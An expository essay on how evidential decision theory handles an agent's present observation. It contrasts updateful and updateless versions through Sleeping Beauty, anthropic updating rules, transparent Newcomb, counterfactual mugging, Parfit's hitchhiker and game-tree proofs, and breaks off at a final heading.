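# Selection bias in evidential decision theory when the agent conditions on its present observation

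## What does an evidential agent do with its present observation?

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the rational choice is the option with the highest expected payoff conditional on choosing it. This is the option the agent would be gladdest to learn it had chosen. Philosophers have argued over EDT since the 1960s, mostly about cases in which an act is a sign of a good outcome without causing it.

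Before an evidential agent compares its options, it has already observed something, if only that it is awake and has a choice to make. If it first conditions on that observation, meaning that it revises its probabilities to take the observation into account, it then averages a plan's payoffs only over the possible worlds in which someone is there to make the observation. Some critics of evidential decision theory see this as selection bias, the same fault as when the way a sample is collected skews an average. Others think the agent reasons correctly from what it knows, and still others trace the disagreement to how people write the problem down.

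### The evidential rule

To compute an act's expected payoff, list the states the world might be in, so that exactly one of them obtains in each possible world. Then weight the payoff in each state by the probability of that state given the act, and add up:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × U(a, s)

In this formula, a is the act, s ranges over the states, and U(a, s) is the payoff of doing a in s. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* derives the formula from an axiom of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. According to this axiom, the desirability of a proposition is an average of the desirability of the different ways it could be true, weighted by each way's probability given the proposition. The formula holds for any list of states that meets the condition, so the agent cannot change the answer by dividing the possibilities more finely.

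The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. An EDT agent expects $1,000,000 conditional on taking only the opaque box and $1,000 conditional on taking both, so it takes only the opaque box.

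Causal decision theory (CDT), the main rival to evidential decision theory, evaluates an act only by what it would cause, and nothing the agent does now can change a past prediction. Whatever the prediction was, both boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone, so CDT recommends taking both.

EDT can recommend taking one box even when the predictor is imperfect. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) work through a case in which the predictor is right 75 per cent of the time. The expected value of taking one box is then 0.75 × $1,000,000 = $750,000, while that of taking two is 0.25 × $1,001,000 + 0.75 × $1,000 = $251,000. With these payoffs, EDT favours one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent.

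### Selection by the act

Discussions of EDT also use "selection bias" for a different problem, illustrated by the smoking lesion. In this case, a lesion disposes people to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. An EDT agent that reasons from the statistics will abstain because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, even though abstaining would not remove the lesion. In the early 1980s, Ellery Eells answered such cases with the "tickle defence", which holds that the agent can notice its own urge to smoke, and that once it has taken the urge into account, its choice gives no further evidence about the lesion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Lewis and John Pollock objected that some agents lack this knowledge of their own beliefs and desires, and that a theory of choice should work for them too.

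*Evidential Decision Theory, Selection Bias, and Reference Classes*, a LessWrong post of 8 July 2013 by the user Qiaochu_Yuan, argues that a naive EDT agent goes wrong in the smoking lesion problem by treating itself as a random sample of everyone who has performed the act, when it in fact chose the act by deliberating about what would follow from it. Qiaochu_Yuan later retracted the argument, though at least one reader continued to agree with it.

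An agent that filters by its present observation leaves worlds out of its average if nobody in them sees what it now sees. It does this even if it fully understands how its act correlates with lesions and predictions.

### Acts, policies and two kinds of value

An act is what the agent does on one occasion. A policy is a rule that fixes an act for each observation the agent might make, such as "take an umbrella if the sky is grey, leave it at home if the sky is blue". With two possible observations and two possible acts, there are four policies, including two that fix the same act whatever the colour of the sky.

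The distinction hardly matters in Newcomb's problem. The boxes look the same whether or not the million is there, so the agent has only one observation to plan for, and choosing a policy is the same as choosing an act. This is one reason the classic debate between EDT and CDT could go on for decades without anyone having to settle what the agent should do with its observation.

Once there are several possible observations, an agent can put two different figures on a policy. Its prior value is its expected payoff over all possible worlds, before any observation. (Much of the literature uses the Latin "ex ante".) Cooper and colleagues describe the corresponding point of view as that of an agent at some earlier time, possibly a hypothetical one, asking what it would like to commit itself to doing. Its conditional value is its expected payoff given that the agent is now making its present observation.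 Writing π for the policy, w for a possible world and o for the observation:

prior value of π = Σ_w P(w | π) × U(w)

conditional value of π = Σ_w P(w | π, o) × U(w)

Suppose a policy pays $10 in worlds with a total probability of one half, and nothing in the rest. In the worlds where it pays, the agent sees a green light. In the others, no light comes on and the agent stays asleep. The policy's prior value is $5, but an agent who sees the green light computes a conditional value of $10. Both calculations are correct, but the first averages over all the worlds and the second only over those where the light comes on. The dispute is over which value should guide the agent's choice.

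The prior point of view also differs between theories. Cooper and colleagues point out that if Newcomb's predictor uses a sample of the agent's DNA taken at birth, a CDT agent making plans at any later age will still plan to take both boxes, because the cause of the prediction is already in the past. An EDT agent planning at the same age will plan to take one box, because its plan is still evidence of what the DNA revealed. The formula above uses the evidential prior value.

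EDT has two versions, which treat the present observation differently. Updateful EDT conditions on the observation and then picks the best option by the revised probabilities. Updateless EDT picks the policy with the highest prior value and then acts as that policy prescribes, whatever it observes. The terms come from online discussions of decision theory, and *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, an essay of February 2024, draws the distinction in nearly these words. It adds that an updateful agent compares only the acts available when it chooses, and that if someone offers it a binding commitment beforehand, committing is one of those acts. So an updateful agent may well commit in advance to something it would refuse to do if it had not committed.

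### Facts about one's own place

The formula for conditional value contains P(w | π, o), but we have not yet specified how to compute it. The agent's observation o is "I am now seeing a green light", which concerns both the world and the agent's own place in it. If o were only a fact about the world, such as "a green light comes on at noon", the agent would rule out the worlds where it is false and rescale the probabilities of the rest.

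The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) retells the best-known illustration, which comes from John Perry. Perry followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged his own cart only when he came to believe that *he* was making a mess. David Lewis went further with an example of two gods who know every fact about the world they inhabit. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest and throws down thunderbolts, yet neither knows which of the two he is.

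A centred observation is information about who, where and when one is. The name comes from Lewis's notion of a centred world, which is a possible world with a marked individual and time, like a map with a "you are here" arrow. Decision theorists can represent acts this way too, since "I take one box" is a proposition about the marked individual.

Lewis thought that "very little" would change in decision theory if one replaced worlds by centred worlds throughout. The replacement has turned out to be harder than that because of how beliefs change over time. The usual rule for revising probabilities, conditionalization, makes an agent certain of whatever she learns and keeps her certain of it forever. At 11:30 a professor is certain that it is not now noon. Half an hour later she should no longer be certain of this, but conditionalization cannot lower her confidence. According to the Stanford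 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers now generally agree that the rule needs some amendment for centred beliefs, and they have proposed many rival amendments. Their disagreement over which to adopt stems largely from one example.

### Sleeping Beauty

*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga 2000) introduced most philosophers to the example. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday, and between the wakings they give her a drug that makes her forget the first. Each waking feels exactly like any other, and Beauty knows the arrangement in advance. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

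Halfers think Beauty should assign heads a probability of one half, because the coin is fair and she knew she would wake at least once, so waking gives her no evidence about the toss. Thirders reason that if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, about a third of the wakings would follow heads. Since Beauty has no reason to treat her present waking as special, they put the probability at one third.

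Elga argues for one third without relying on repetitions of the experiment. On waking, Beauty is in one of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. If she learned that the coin had landed tails, she could not tell Monday from Tuesday and should think them equally likely. She should therefore give the two tails situations equal credence. If she learned instead that it was Monday, her credence in heads should be one half, because the researchers wake her on Monday either way and could wait until that night to toss the fair coin. She should therefore give heads-and-Monday the same credence as tails-and-Monday. All three situations then get equal credence, so her credence in heads should be one third.

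Elga admits that this result is curious. Beauty's credence in heads falls from one half on Sunday to one third on Monday, although she has learned nothing that rules out any possible world and has not yet taken the drug. Elga explains that Beauty's position in time used to be irrelevant to the coin and is now relevant, because if today is Tuesday the coin must have landed tails. Halfers find this explanation hard to accept.

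### Three rules for weighing worlds

The two answers come from general rules for updating prior probabilities on a centred observation. Let N_w(o) be the number of observers in world w who make observation o, and N_w the number of observers in w who belong to some chosen reference class. An observer can be momentary, so that Beauty on Monday and Beauty on Tuesday count as two. Each rule multiplies each world's prior probability by a factor, then rescales the results to add up to one.

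| Rule | Factor for world w | Beauty's credence in heads |
|---|---|---|
| Self-indication assumption (SIA) | N_w(o) | 1/3 |
| Self-sampling assumption (SSA), minimal reference class | 1 if anyone in w makes the observation, otherwise 0 | 1/2 |
| SSA, wider reference class | N_w(o) / N_w | depends on the class |

SIA gives the heads world a weight of ½ × 1 and the tails world a weight of ½ × 2. The ratio is one to two, so Beauty's credence in heads is one third, the thirder answer. Minimal-reference-class SSA rules out only worlds in which nobody makes the observation. Both of Beauty's possible worlds contain a waking, so neither is ruled out and her credence in heads stays at one half.

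Widening the reference class changes Beauty's credence in heads. If the class also includes her last waking moment on Sunday, one of the two moments in the heads world is a waking in the experiment, compared with two of the three in the tails world, and her credence in heads is 3/7. If the class instead gains a hundred unrelated moments, the same hundred in both worlds, her credence falls to about 0.336, close to the thirder's 1/3. A defender of wide-class SSA therefore needs to explain which moments belong in the class.

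*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* explains how the rules differ by splitting the chance that an agent makes observation o in world w into the chance that the agent exists in w and the chance that, if it exists, it is one of those who observe o. If the agent is equally likely to be any of the observers in w, the second chance is N_w(o)/N_w. An adherent of wide-class SSA takes the agent's existence for granted and uses this ratio. An adherent of SIA holds that the agent was more likely to exist the more observers there are, so they multiply the ratio by N_w and get N_w(o). Minimal-class SSA corresponds to the view that no chance process determined which observer the agent would be.

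The difference also arises in Newcomb's problem. Cooper and colleagues use a coin toss to construct a predictor that is 75 per cent accurate. On heads, the predictor fills the opaque box at random. On tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box if the simulated agent takes one box. The agent therefore chooses once on heads and twice on tails, just as Beauty wakes once or twice, and it cannot tell whether it is in the simulation. A halfer gives probability 1/4 to being in the simulation, and a thirder gives 1/3.

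Which rule an agent uses to form its beliefs is a separate question from whether it acts on its updated beliefs. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* states that the rule makes no difference to what an updateless agent chooses, because its choice depends on prior values alone. An updateful agent needs some rule and may adopt any of the three, but even the most cautious one does not remove the filter. In a version of the experiment where the researchers let Beauty sleep through both days on heads, SIA and both forms of SSA give heads a probability of zero if she wakes. An updateful Beauty will then value every policy by its outcome in the tails world.

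## How does the observation distort the value of a policy?

A policy's conditional value leaves out the worlds where nobody makes the observation, so an updateful agent can misjudge a policy if much of the policy's gain or loss occurs in those worlds.

### Splitting the prior value

Take a policy π and an observation o, and let p be the chance, given π, that someone makes the observation. Write V for the policy's prior value, C for its conditional value, and R for its average payoff in the remaining worlds. To connect these quantities, start from the definition of V and group its terms:

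V = Σ_(w with o) P(w | π) × U(w) + Σ_(w without o) P(w | π) × U(w)

Conditioning on o divides the probability of every world with the observation by p, and sets the probability of every other world to zero. For a world with the observation, then, P(w | π) = p × P(w | π, o), and taking p outside the sum over those worlds leaves pC. The same step with 1 − p turns the sum over the other worlds into (1 − p)R. Hence

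V = pC + (1 − p)R

This is the law of total expectation, and it is not specific to EDT. p must be above zero, because otherwise there are no worlds for C to average over. The law also needs care when several copies of the agent make the same observation. In the cases below, at most one observer in each world makes it, so SIA and minimal-reference-class SSA give the same C.

Now suppose that an agent has made the observation and is comparing policy 1 with policy 2. Subtracting one prior value from the other and rearranging gives

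V₁ − V₂ = p₁(C₁ − C₂) + (1 − p₁)(R₁ − R₂) + (p₁ − p₂)(C₂ − R₂)

An updateful agent considers only C₁ − C₂, so it ignores (1 − p₁)(R₁ − R₂) and (p₁ − p₂)(C₂ − R₂). The first term matters when one policy does better than the other in the worlds without the observation. The second matters when the observation is more likely under one policy and the worlds with it are better or worse than the worlds without it. If p and R are the same for both policies, C and V rank them the same way.

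Since p is a probability conditional on the policy, it can differ between policies even if neither has any causal influence on the observation. The policy only needs to be evidence about whether the observation occurs.

### Survivors

The most familiar error of this kind is survivorship bias. Suppose a thousand trading firms follow a bold policy and another thousand follow a cautious one. Half the bold firms fail within the year and lose $10 million each, while the other half earn $3 million each. Of the cautious firms, 95 per cent survive and earn $1 million each, and the rest fail and lose $10 million each.

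An analyst who surveys the firms still trading at the end of the year finds 500 bold ones that made 3 each and 950 cautious ones that made 1 each. Bold looks three times as good. The prior values are

bold: 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−10) = −3.5

cautious: 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) = 0.45

R is −10 under both policies, so the analyst's mistake comes entirely from the difference in p. The bold policy's advantage among survivors contributes 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1 to the comparison, and its lower chance of survival contributes (0.5 − 0.95) × (1 + 10) = −4.95. The bold survivors would have to earn 10.9 each for the two policies to have equal value.

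None of this harms a firm that has already survived the year, because it no longer faces the risk or the choice. An owner who has forgotten which policy her surviving firm followed should hope it was the bold one, since surviving bold firms have 3 in the bank and surviving cautious ones have 1. C is the right figure for estimating how rich she is.

She need not go wrong about next year either. If she faces the same two policies at the same odds, her average still includes all the worlds in which her firm fails next year, because she has not yet observed whether it will survive. Updateful EDT then gives −3.5 for the bold policy and 0.45 for the cautious one, so she chooses the cautious one. The survivors' figures mislead only someone who applies them to a future risk, such as a newcomer who reads the analyst's survey.

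An agent can misjudge its own choice only if it has already made the observation and its choice still bears on how likely that observation was, or on what happens in worlds where the agent doesn't make it. This combination is unusual. A trader who knows that she has survived, for example, has usually already carried out the policy that put her at risk. Decision theorists typically create the combination by adding a predictor, who acts in advance on a forecast of what the agent would do.

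### Transparent Newcomb

In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares present a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. They credit it to Gary Drescher, author of *Good and Real* (2006). Box A holds $1,000. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if it expected the agent to take only box B on seeing both boxes full. Otherwise, it left box B empty. The agent looks at the boxes and then chooses.

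The predictor's rule needs the condition "on seeing both boxes full" for the problem to make sense. Arbital's *Transparent Newcomb's Problem*, an online encyclopedia entry, describes an agent who would take both boxes if B were full and only B if it were empty. If the rule were to fill B for agents who end up taking one box, the predictor could not get this agent right, because filling B would make the agent take both boxes and leaving it empty would make the agent take one. With the conditional rule, the predictor only has to forecast the agent's response to a full box.

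Arbital also stipulates that the predictor is 99 per cent accurate. If the predictor were perfect, an agent disposed to take both boxes would never see a full box B, so its p would be zero and its C undefined. If such an agent did see a full box, it would have to reason about an event that its own policy ruled out.

The agent has four policies to choose from. For an agent that sees a full box, their values in dollars are as follows.

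| If B is full | If B is empty | p | C | R | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| take B alone | take both | 0.99 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 990,010 |
| take both | take both | 0.01 | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| take B alone | take B alone | 0.99 | 1,000,000 | 0 | 990,000 |
| take both | take B alone | 0.01 | 1,001,000 | 0 | 10,010 |

Taking B alone when it is empty only loses $1,000, so the interesting comparison is between the two policies that take both boxes when B is empty. R is $1,000 for both, and they differ only in p and C. C is $1,000 higher for the agent that takes both boxes when it sees B full, but V is $979,010 higher for the agent that takes only B. Leaving box A behind lowers V by 0.99 × $1,000 = $990 because C is smaller, and raises it by 0.98 × $1,000,000 = $980,000 because p is larger.

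Updateful EDT therefore takes both boxes, even though it takes only one when box B is opaque. In the opaque case, taking one box is good news because it is evidence that box B contains the million. Here the agent already sees the million, so, as Arbital notes, its choice can bring no further good news about the box. If it learned that it was going to take both, it would conclude that the predictor had made a mistake and would still believe that the million was there.

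The result does not require a very accurate predictor. Leaving box A behind has the higher prior value whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds about 50.03 per cent. C favours taking both boxes at every accuracy for which it is defined, because an agent who sees the money has no further use for the predictor's reliability.

The accuracy in these calculations has to be the probability of a correct prediction given the agent's policy, which a record of past games may not show. In Arbital's version, the record is that everyone who has seen a full box B has taken only that box. Some people who found it empty have protested that they would have taken it alone had it been full, but nobody can check. The record is also a selected sample, because it leaves out everyone who saw an empty box. Suppose that only 1 per cent of players would take a full box B alone, and that the predictor is right about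 each kind of player 99 per cent of the time. Of all players, 0.99 per cent then see a full box and take it alone, and another 0.99 per cent see a full box and take both. An observer who looked only at the full boxes would put the accuracy at 50 per cent.

### Paying not to look

An agent that knows it will choose by C may want to avoid the observation. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an EDT agent would pay to be blindfolded before it sees the transparent boxes. If the predictor foresees the blindfold and predicts what the agent will do while wearing it, the agent faces the ordinary Newcomb's problem, in which EDT takes one box and expects $990,000. Without the blindfold, the agent expects $11,000, so it would pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold.

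*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) contains a formal two-step version called "Newcomb with Looking". The agent first chooses whether to look into the opaque box, and then how many boxes to take. If it looks, it receives the percept "empty" or "full". Because looking is a separate act in this version, an agent can compare the value of looking with the value of not looking.

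Yudkowsky and Soares count it against EDT that the agent would pay to stay ignorant, since economists usually assume that a rational agent never expects to lose by receiving information. The agent loses because the predictor knows it will respond to a full box by taking both, even though the information is true and the agent draws no false conclusion from it. If the agent could commit beforehand to leaving box A behind, it could look at the boxes without losing anything.

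An agent that ranks policies by V can still use what it sees. Arbital describes a trick in which the agent, on seeing that box B is full, takes B alone only if the S&P 500 share index closes higher that day. The predictor must therefore forecast the index to predict the agent's choice. If the index is equally likely to rise or fall, and the predictor's forecasts are 99 per cent accurate either way, then p is 0.5, and an agent who sees a full box can be 99 per cent confident that the index will rise. Arbital suggests that the agent borrow money and buy call options, which pay off if the index goes up, and then wait until the end of the day to choose its boxes. A policy of buying options if the box is full makes full use of the observation, and its prior value includes the profit.

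### Counterfactual mugging

In transparent Newcomb the agent's choice is evidence about which worlds come about, but in the next case it has no bearing on that. Vladimir Nesov posed this case in a 2009 LessWrong post called *Counterfactual Mugging*. A commenter pointed out that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported a similar case in 2007, which the commenter credited to someone named Korff.

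Omega, a completely honest predictor, tells an agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, and Omega asks the agent for $100. If it had come up heads, Omega would have predicted whether the agent would pay on tails, and would have given the agent $10,000 if it predicted that the agent would. The agent first hears of this arrangement after the toss.

Let the observation be the request for money. It occurs on tails and only on tails, so p is 0.5 whatever the agent's policy. C is −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing. R is $10,000 for paying, because in the heads worlds Omega rewards the agent for what it would have done, and $0 for refusing. The prior values follow:

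paying: 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 10,000 = 4,950

refusing: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0 = 0

All the benefit of paying lies in R. Once the agent has conditioned on tails, the heads worlds have probability zero, and no correlation between its choice and Omega's prediction can change that. LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* accordingly lists EDT and CDT as refusing to pay, and updateless decision theory as paying. The predictor need not be perfect here either. If it is right with probability a, paying has the higher prior value whenever a exceeds 50.5 per cent.

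Nesov adds two stipulations that rule out easy reasons to pay. The deal is unique, so paying cannot earn the agent a reputation with Omega. The coin is also deterministic, so on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics it lands the same way in almost every branch. This means the agent cannot justify paying the $100 on the grounds that it buys $10,000 for a real counterpart in another branch. The heads worlds are possibilities that did not happen, and the agent has to decide whether they should matter to it.

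He also describes how an agent with advance warning could sign a contract with a third party under which it loses $1,000 if it refuses Omega's request. This changes C, because on tails refusing now costs $1,000 and paying costs $100. An updateful agent would then pay, and Omega, foreseeing this, would hand over the $10,000 on heads.

The case also separates two kinds of remedy. Timeless decision theory, an earlier proposal by Yudkowsky, has the agent ask what would have happened if its decision algorithm had given a different output. According to Arbital, such an agent leaves box A behind in transparent Newcomb even after updating on what it sees, because it reasons that box B would have been empty if its algorithm had said "take both". That deals with a difference in p. In counterfactual mugging, the coin would have come up tails whatever the algorithm said, so the same reasoning doesn't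 favor paying. The LessWrong Wiki describes the theory's answer to this problem as seemingly undefined.

### Which worlds belong in R?

Commenters on Nesov's post raised a problem with relying on V. They imagined a second being, No-mega, which gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. If No-mega is as likely to appear as Omega, it is bad to be disposed to pay Omega.

One commenter considered a version in which a box releases either No-mega, with probability q, or Omega, with probability 1 − q. With Nesov's payoffs, an agent who would pay expects (1 − q) × $4,950 before the box opens, and an agent who would refuse expects q × $10,000. Paying is better only if q is below about 0.33. But an agent facing Omega after the coin has landed tails computes the same C as before, whatever q is.

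Another commenter replied that Omega's existence is a given in Nesov's problem, and that someone who meets Omega has no reason to think a No-mega is also watching. The reply preserves the figure of $4,950 by updating on Omega's presence but not on the coin. The identity V = pC + (1 − p)R holds for any prior, but it doesn't determine which prior to use. An agent that chooses by V, unlike one that chooses by C, needs a view about the worlds it has ruled out, and its choice can depend on how early a prior it uses.

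### A case with both errors

Both p and R can differ at once. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) describe a trading program that has invested in a company whose chief executive may have to resign over a scandal. The program gives the scandal a probability of 0.4 per cent and would lose $150 million if it happened. An honest researcher, who can predict the program perfectly and knows whether there is a scandal, sends it a message asking for $100 million. She does so only if there is no scandal and she predicts that the program will pay, or there is a scandal and she predicts that it will refuse. The message explains all this.

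In millions of dollars, the two policies come out like this:

| On receiving the message | p | C | R | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pay | 0.996 | −100 | −150 | −100.2 |
| refuse | 0.004 | −150 | 0 | −0.6 |

A program that pays receives the message whenever there is no scandal, which is nearly always, while one that refuses receives it only when there is a scandal. Updateful EDT conditions on having received the message, so it compares a loss of 100 million from paying with a loss of 150 million from the scandal, and it pays. But when the two policies are evaluated before any message arrives, the expected loss from paying is 99.6 million greater than from refusing.

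Of the two omissions, the difference in p matters far more here than the difference in R. Paying looks better by 50 among the worlds with the message, which contributes 0.996 × 50 = 49.8. Its worse R contributes only 0.004 × (−150) = −0.6, because a scandal is unlikely. The difference in p contributes 0.992 × (−150) = −148.8, which outweighs the gain of 49.8 and makes paying the worse policy.

Soares and Fallenstein's objection applies to the combination of EDT with conditioning on the observation. They present the case as a failure of evidential reasoning, since paying the researcher does nothing to prevent a scandal, but the values under V in the table are also evidential. Each weights worlds by their probability given the policy and uses no information about causes. Before any message arrives, the program's policy is no evidence about the scandal, which has a probability of 0.4 per cent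 either way. Paying becomes evidence against a scandal only once the program conditions on having received the message. Updateless EDT does not condition on the message, so it would refuse to pay.

They also argue more generally that an agent that picks a policy can always choose to do what an updateful agent would do at each observation, so it never has to accept a worse result. This is correct as long as "worse" is measured by V. A defender of updating would not accept V as the measure for an agent that already has the message, and whether such an agent errs is a separate dispute.

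### Parfit's hitchhiker

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) imagines that his car breaks down at midnight in a desert. He stops the only other driver and offers her a great reward, to be paid on arrival, if she will take him home. He cannot lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. He is also "never self-denying", meaning that he never does what he believes will be worse for him. Paying once he is home would be worse for him, so he knows that he would not pay. The driver sees this in his face, and he spends the night in the desert.

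Parfit considers the reply that the traveller could decide to keep his promise, since that would be better for him. He rejects it: "I cannot decide to do what I know that I shall not do." The traveller loses at the roadside because he correctly foresees how he will choose at home. The driver reads him perfectly, so p is zero for a traveller who would refuse to pay. Such a traveller never makes the observation "I am home and have yet to pay", so he has no C to compute.

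Parfit used the story to argue about dispositions and self-interest. He thought the traveller would be better off being trustworthy and that, under a theory of self-interest, he should become trustworthy if he could. He did not think this made the theory fail in its own terms.

A later version by Yudkowsky and Soares has higher stakes. The driver wants $1,000 from a cash machine in the city and detects lies with 99 per cent accuracy. The traveller will die if left in the desert, which they count as equivalent to losing $1,000,000.

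Take the observation to be "I have reached the city". C is −$1,000 for paying and $0 for refusing, p is 0.99 and 0.01, and R is −$1,000,000 for both. The prior values are

paying: 0.99 × (−1,000) + 0.01 × (−1,000,000) = −10,990

refusing: 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × (−1,000,000) = −990,000

The gap is $979,010, exactly as in transparent Newcomb. Adding $1,001,000 to every payoff in the hitchhiker problem gives the payoffs in transparent Newcomb, and adding the same constant to every payoff doesn't change any comparison. So Yudkowsky and Soares are right, on these numbers, to call the problems precisely equivalent. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) relies on the same equivalence when it models transparent Newcomb and invites the reader to treat the model as one of the hitchhiker problem too.

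People nevertheless tend to respond to them differently. Yudkowsky and Soares report that the common view is to take both boxes, while many people feel that the traveller should pay. They suggest that the money in the box is vivid in one story and the death in the other, and that cheating someone who has saved one's life is also a moral matter. They conclude that intuitions so sensitive to framing deserve little trust. The moral difference may be more than framing, though. A traveller who cares more about keeping her word than about $1,000 loses nothing by paying, so C itself favours payment. The case is a test only if we suppose, as Parfit did, that paying is worse for the traveller once she has arrived.

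In the deadly version, unlike the earlier cases, the agent is dead in the excluded worlds. Someone who finds box B empty can see what her disposition lost her, but a traveller left in the desert does not survive to see it. The driver rescued every traveller who reaches the cash machine, and those who then refuse to pay all keep their $1,000. In a survey of survivors, refusing would therefore look like the better policy, even though most travellers who follow it die. The same bias affects a survey of surviving trading firms, but the traveller at the cash machine has yet to choose.

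To compute V, the traveller must assign a value to worlds in which she is dead. The exact figure hardly matters, because paying has the higher prior value as long as death is worse for her than losing about $1,010. Only a traveller who believed, like Epicurus, that death is nothing to the person who dies would set R to zero, and for her keeping the money would have the higher value under both V and C.

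## When does conditioning leave the best choice unchanged?

In every case so far where updateful EDT chose an option with a lower prior value, someone was responding to the agent's policy: a predictor, a driver who could read faces, or a researcher deciding whether to send a message. Few everyday decisions involve anyone like this. A walker who looks at the sky before deciding whether to take an umbrella also ignores the worlds where the sky is a different colour, but the option that looks best to her afterwards is the one that would have looked best beforehand. We can prove this with game trees, which are diagrams of decisions with several stages.

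### The umbrella as a game tree

A game tree begins at a single node and branches until each path ends in a payoff. The branches at a chance node have fixed probabilities, while the agent chooses which branch to take at a decision node. Decision nodes that the agent cannot tell apart form an information set. The agent has the same options at each of these nodes and its policy must treat them alike, so an information set corresponds to an observation. A policy assigns to each information set either one option or a probability distribution over the options.

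The walker's tree starts with a chance node that has three branches: a grey morning followed by rain (probability 0.3), a grey morning and a dry day (0.3), and a blue morning and a dry day (0.4). The walker sees the sky but not the afternoon's weather, so the two grey nodes form one information set and the blue node forms another. Carrying the umbrella lowers her payoff by 1, and getting soaked lowers it by 5. She leaves the umbrella at home on blue mornings and has to decide what to do on grey ones.

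| On a grey morning | p | C | R | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| carry the umbrella | 0.6 | −1 | 0 | −0.6 |
| leave it at home | 0.6 | −2.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

Once she has seen a grey sky, she ignores the blue mornings, which had 40 per cent of the prior probability. C and V therefore differ, but both favour carrying the umbrella. Carrying it is better by 1.5 under C and by 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9 under V.

### Why the ranking stays the same

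The same relation holds in any tree of this kind. Suppose two policies differ only at an information set I. The probability of a path is the product of its branch probabilities, some set by chance and the rest by the agent's policy.

The probability p that play reaches I is the same under both policies. Every path that reaches I has a first node in I, and the agent has made no choice at I before that node. All the branches leading to it therefore have the same probability under both policies, and p is the sum of the probabilities of these first arrivals. Counting only first arrivals ensures that each path counts once, even if it later returns to I.

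Now take the paths that never reach I. They contain no choice at I, so they too have the same probabilities under both policies, and they end in the same payoffs. Their contribution to the prior value, (1 − p)R, is therefore a constant, K. For any option a at I,

V(a) = pC(a) + K

C(a) = (V(a) − K) / p

Subtracting a constant from every option's value and dividing by a positive constant cannot change how the options rank. So if the rest of the policy stays fixed, the option at I with the highest conditional value also has the highest prior value.

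Each problem case breaks a step of this argument. In transparent Newcomb, the probability of a first arrival varies with the agent's choice at I, because the predictor acts on a forecast of that choice. In counterfactual mugging, p is constant but K is not, because what Omega pays on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails.

The proof requires that chance probabilities be fixed, so that the agent's policy is no evidence about any chance event. This rules out evidence that comes from a common cause as well as from a prediction. Suppose a gene made people more likely both to live in cloudy places and to carry umbrellas. A policy of carrying an umbrella on grey mornings might then be evidence that the sky was going to be grey, even though nobody had predicted anything.

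### When the agent forgets

The proof allows a path to pass through I more than once, but an agent on such a path needs a rule for assigning probabilities to the paths it might be on. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues study decisions of this kind in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023). "Imperfect recall" means that the agent forgets something it once knew. Sometimes it forgets by design, as in one of their examples, a driving assistant that has to judge a human driver's skill but is not allowed to store information about that person.

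The main example has two information sets. At the first, the agent chooses left, centre or right. If it chooses left, it returns to the same information set and chooses again, without remembering that it has already chosen. Right leads to the second information set, where it chooses X or Y. The agent receives 5 for choosing left, then right, then X, and 1 for choosing right immediately and then Y. It receives 0 for every other path.

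Suppose its policy is to go left or right with equal probability and then always to choose X. At the first information set, how likely should it think it is that it is on a path where it goes right at once? Under the rule called generalised double halving, the probability of a path z, given policy π and information set I, is

P(z | π) / P(I | π) if z passes through I at least once, and 0 otherwise

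Here P(I | π), the probability of reaching I at all, is p. Every path in the example passes through the first information set, so p is 1 and the answer is one half. Generalised thirding, the version of SIA for game trees, multiplies each path's probability by the number of times it visits I and then rescales. A path that begins with left visits the set twice, so the weights are ½ × 1 for going right at once and ½ × 2 for going left first, and the answer is one third.

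Generalised double halving is minimal-reference-class SSA applied to paths. The word "double" comes from Sleeping Beauty, where someone who follows the rule gives heads a probability of one half on waking and keeps it at one half if told that it is Monday. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the rule in 1997 under the name "z-consistency".

An EDT agent at I that considers an option supposes that it also takes that option whenever else it visits I, because its present choice is evidence about its choices at nodes it can't tell apart. It keeps the rest of its policy fixed. The conditional value of option a is then

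C(a) = Σ_(z through I) P(z | π with a at I) × u(z) / P(I | π)

where u(z) is the payoff at the end of path z. Each path appears once in this sum, however often it visits I. Multiplying by p therefore gives exactly the part of V that comes from paths through I, and the proof goes through as before.

### The theorem and its assumptions

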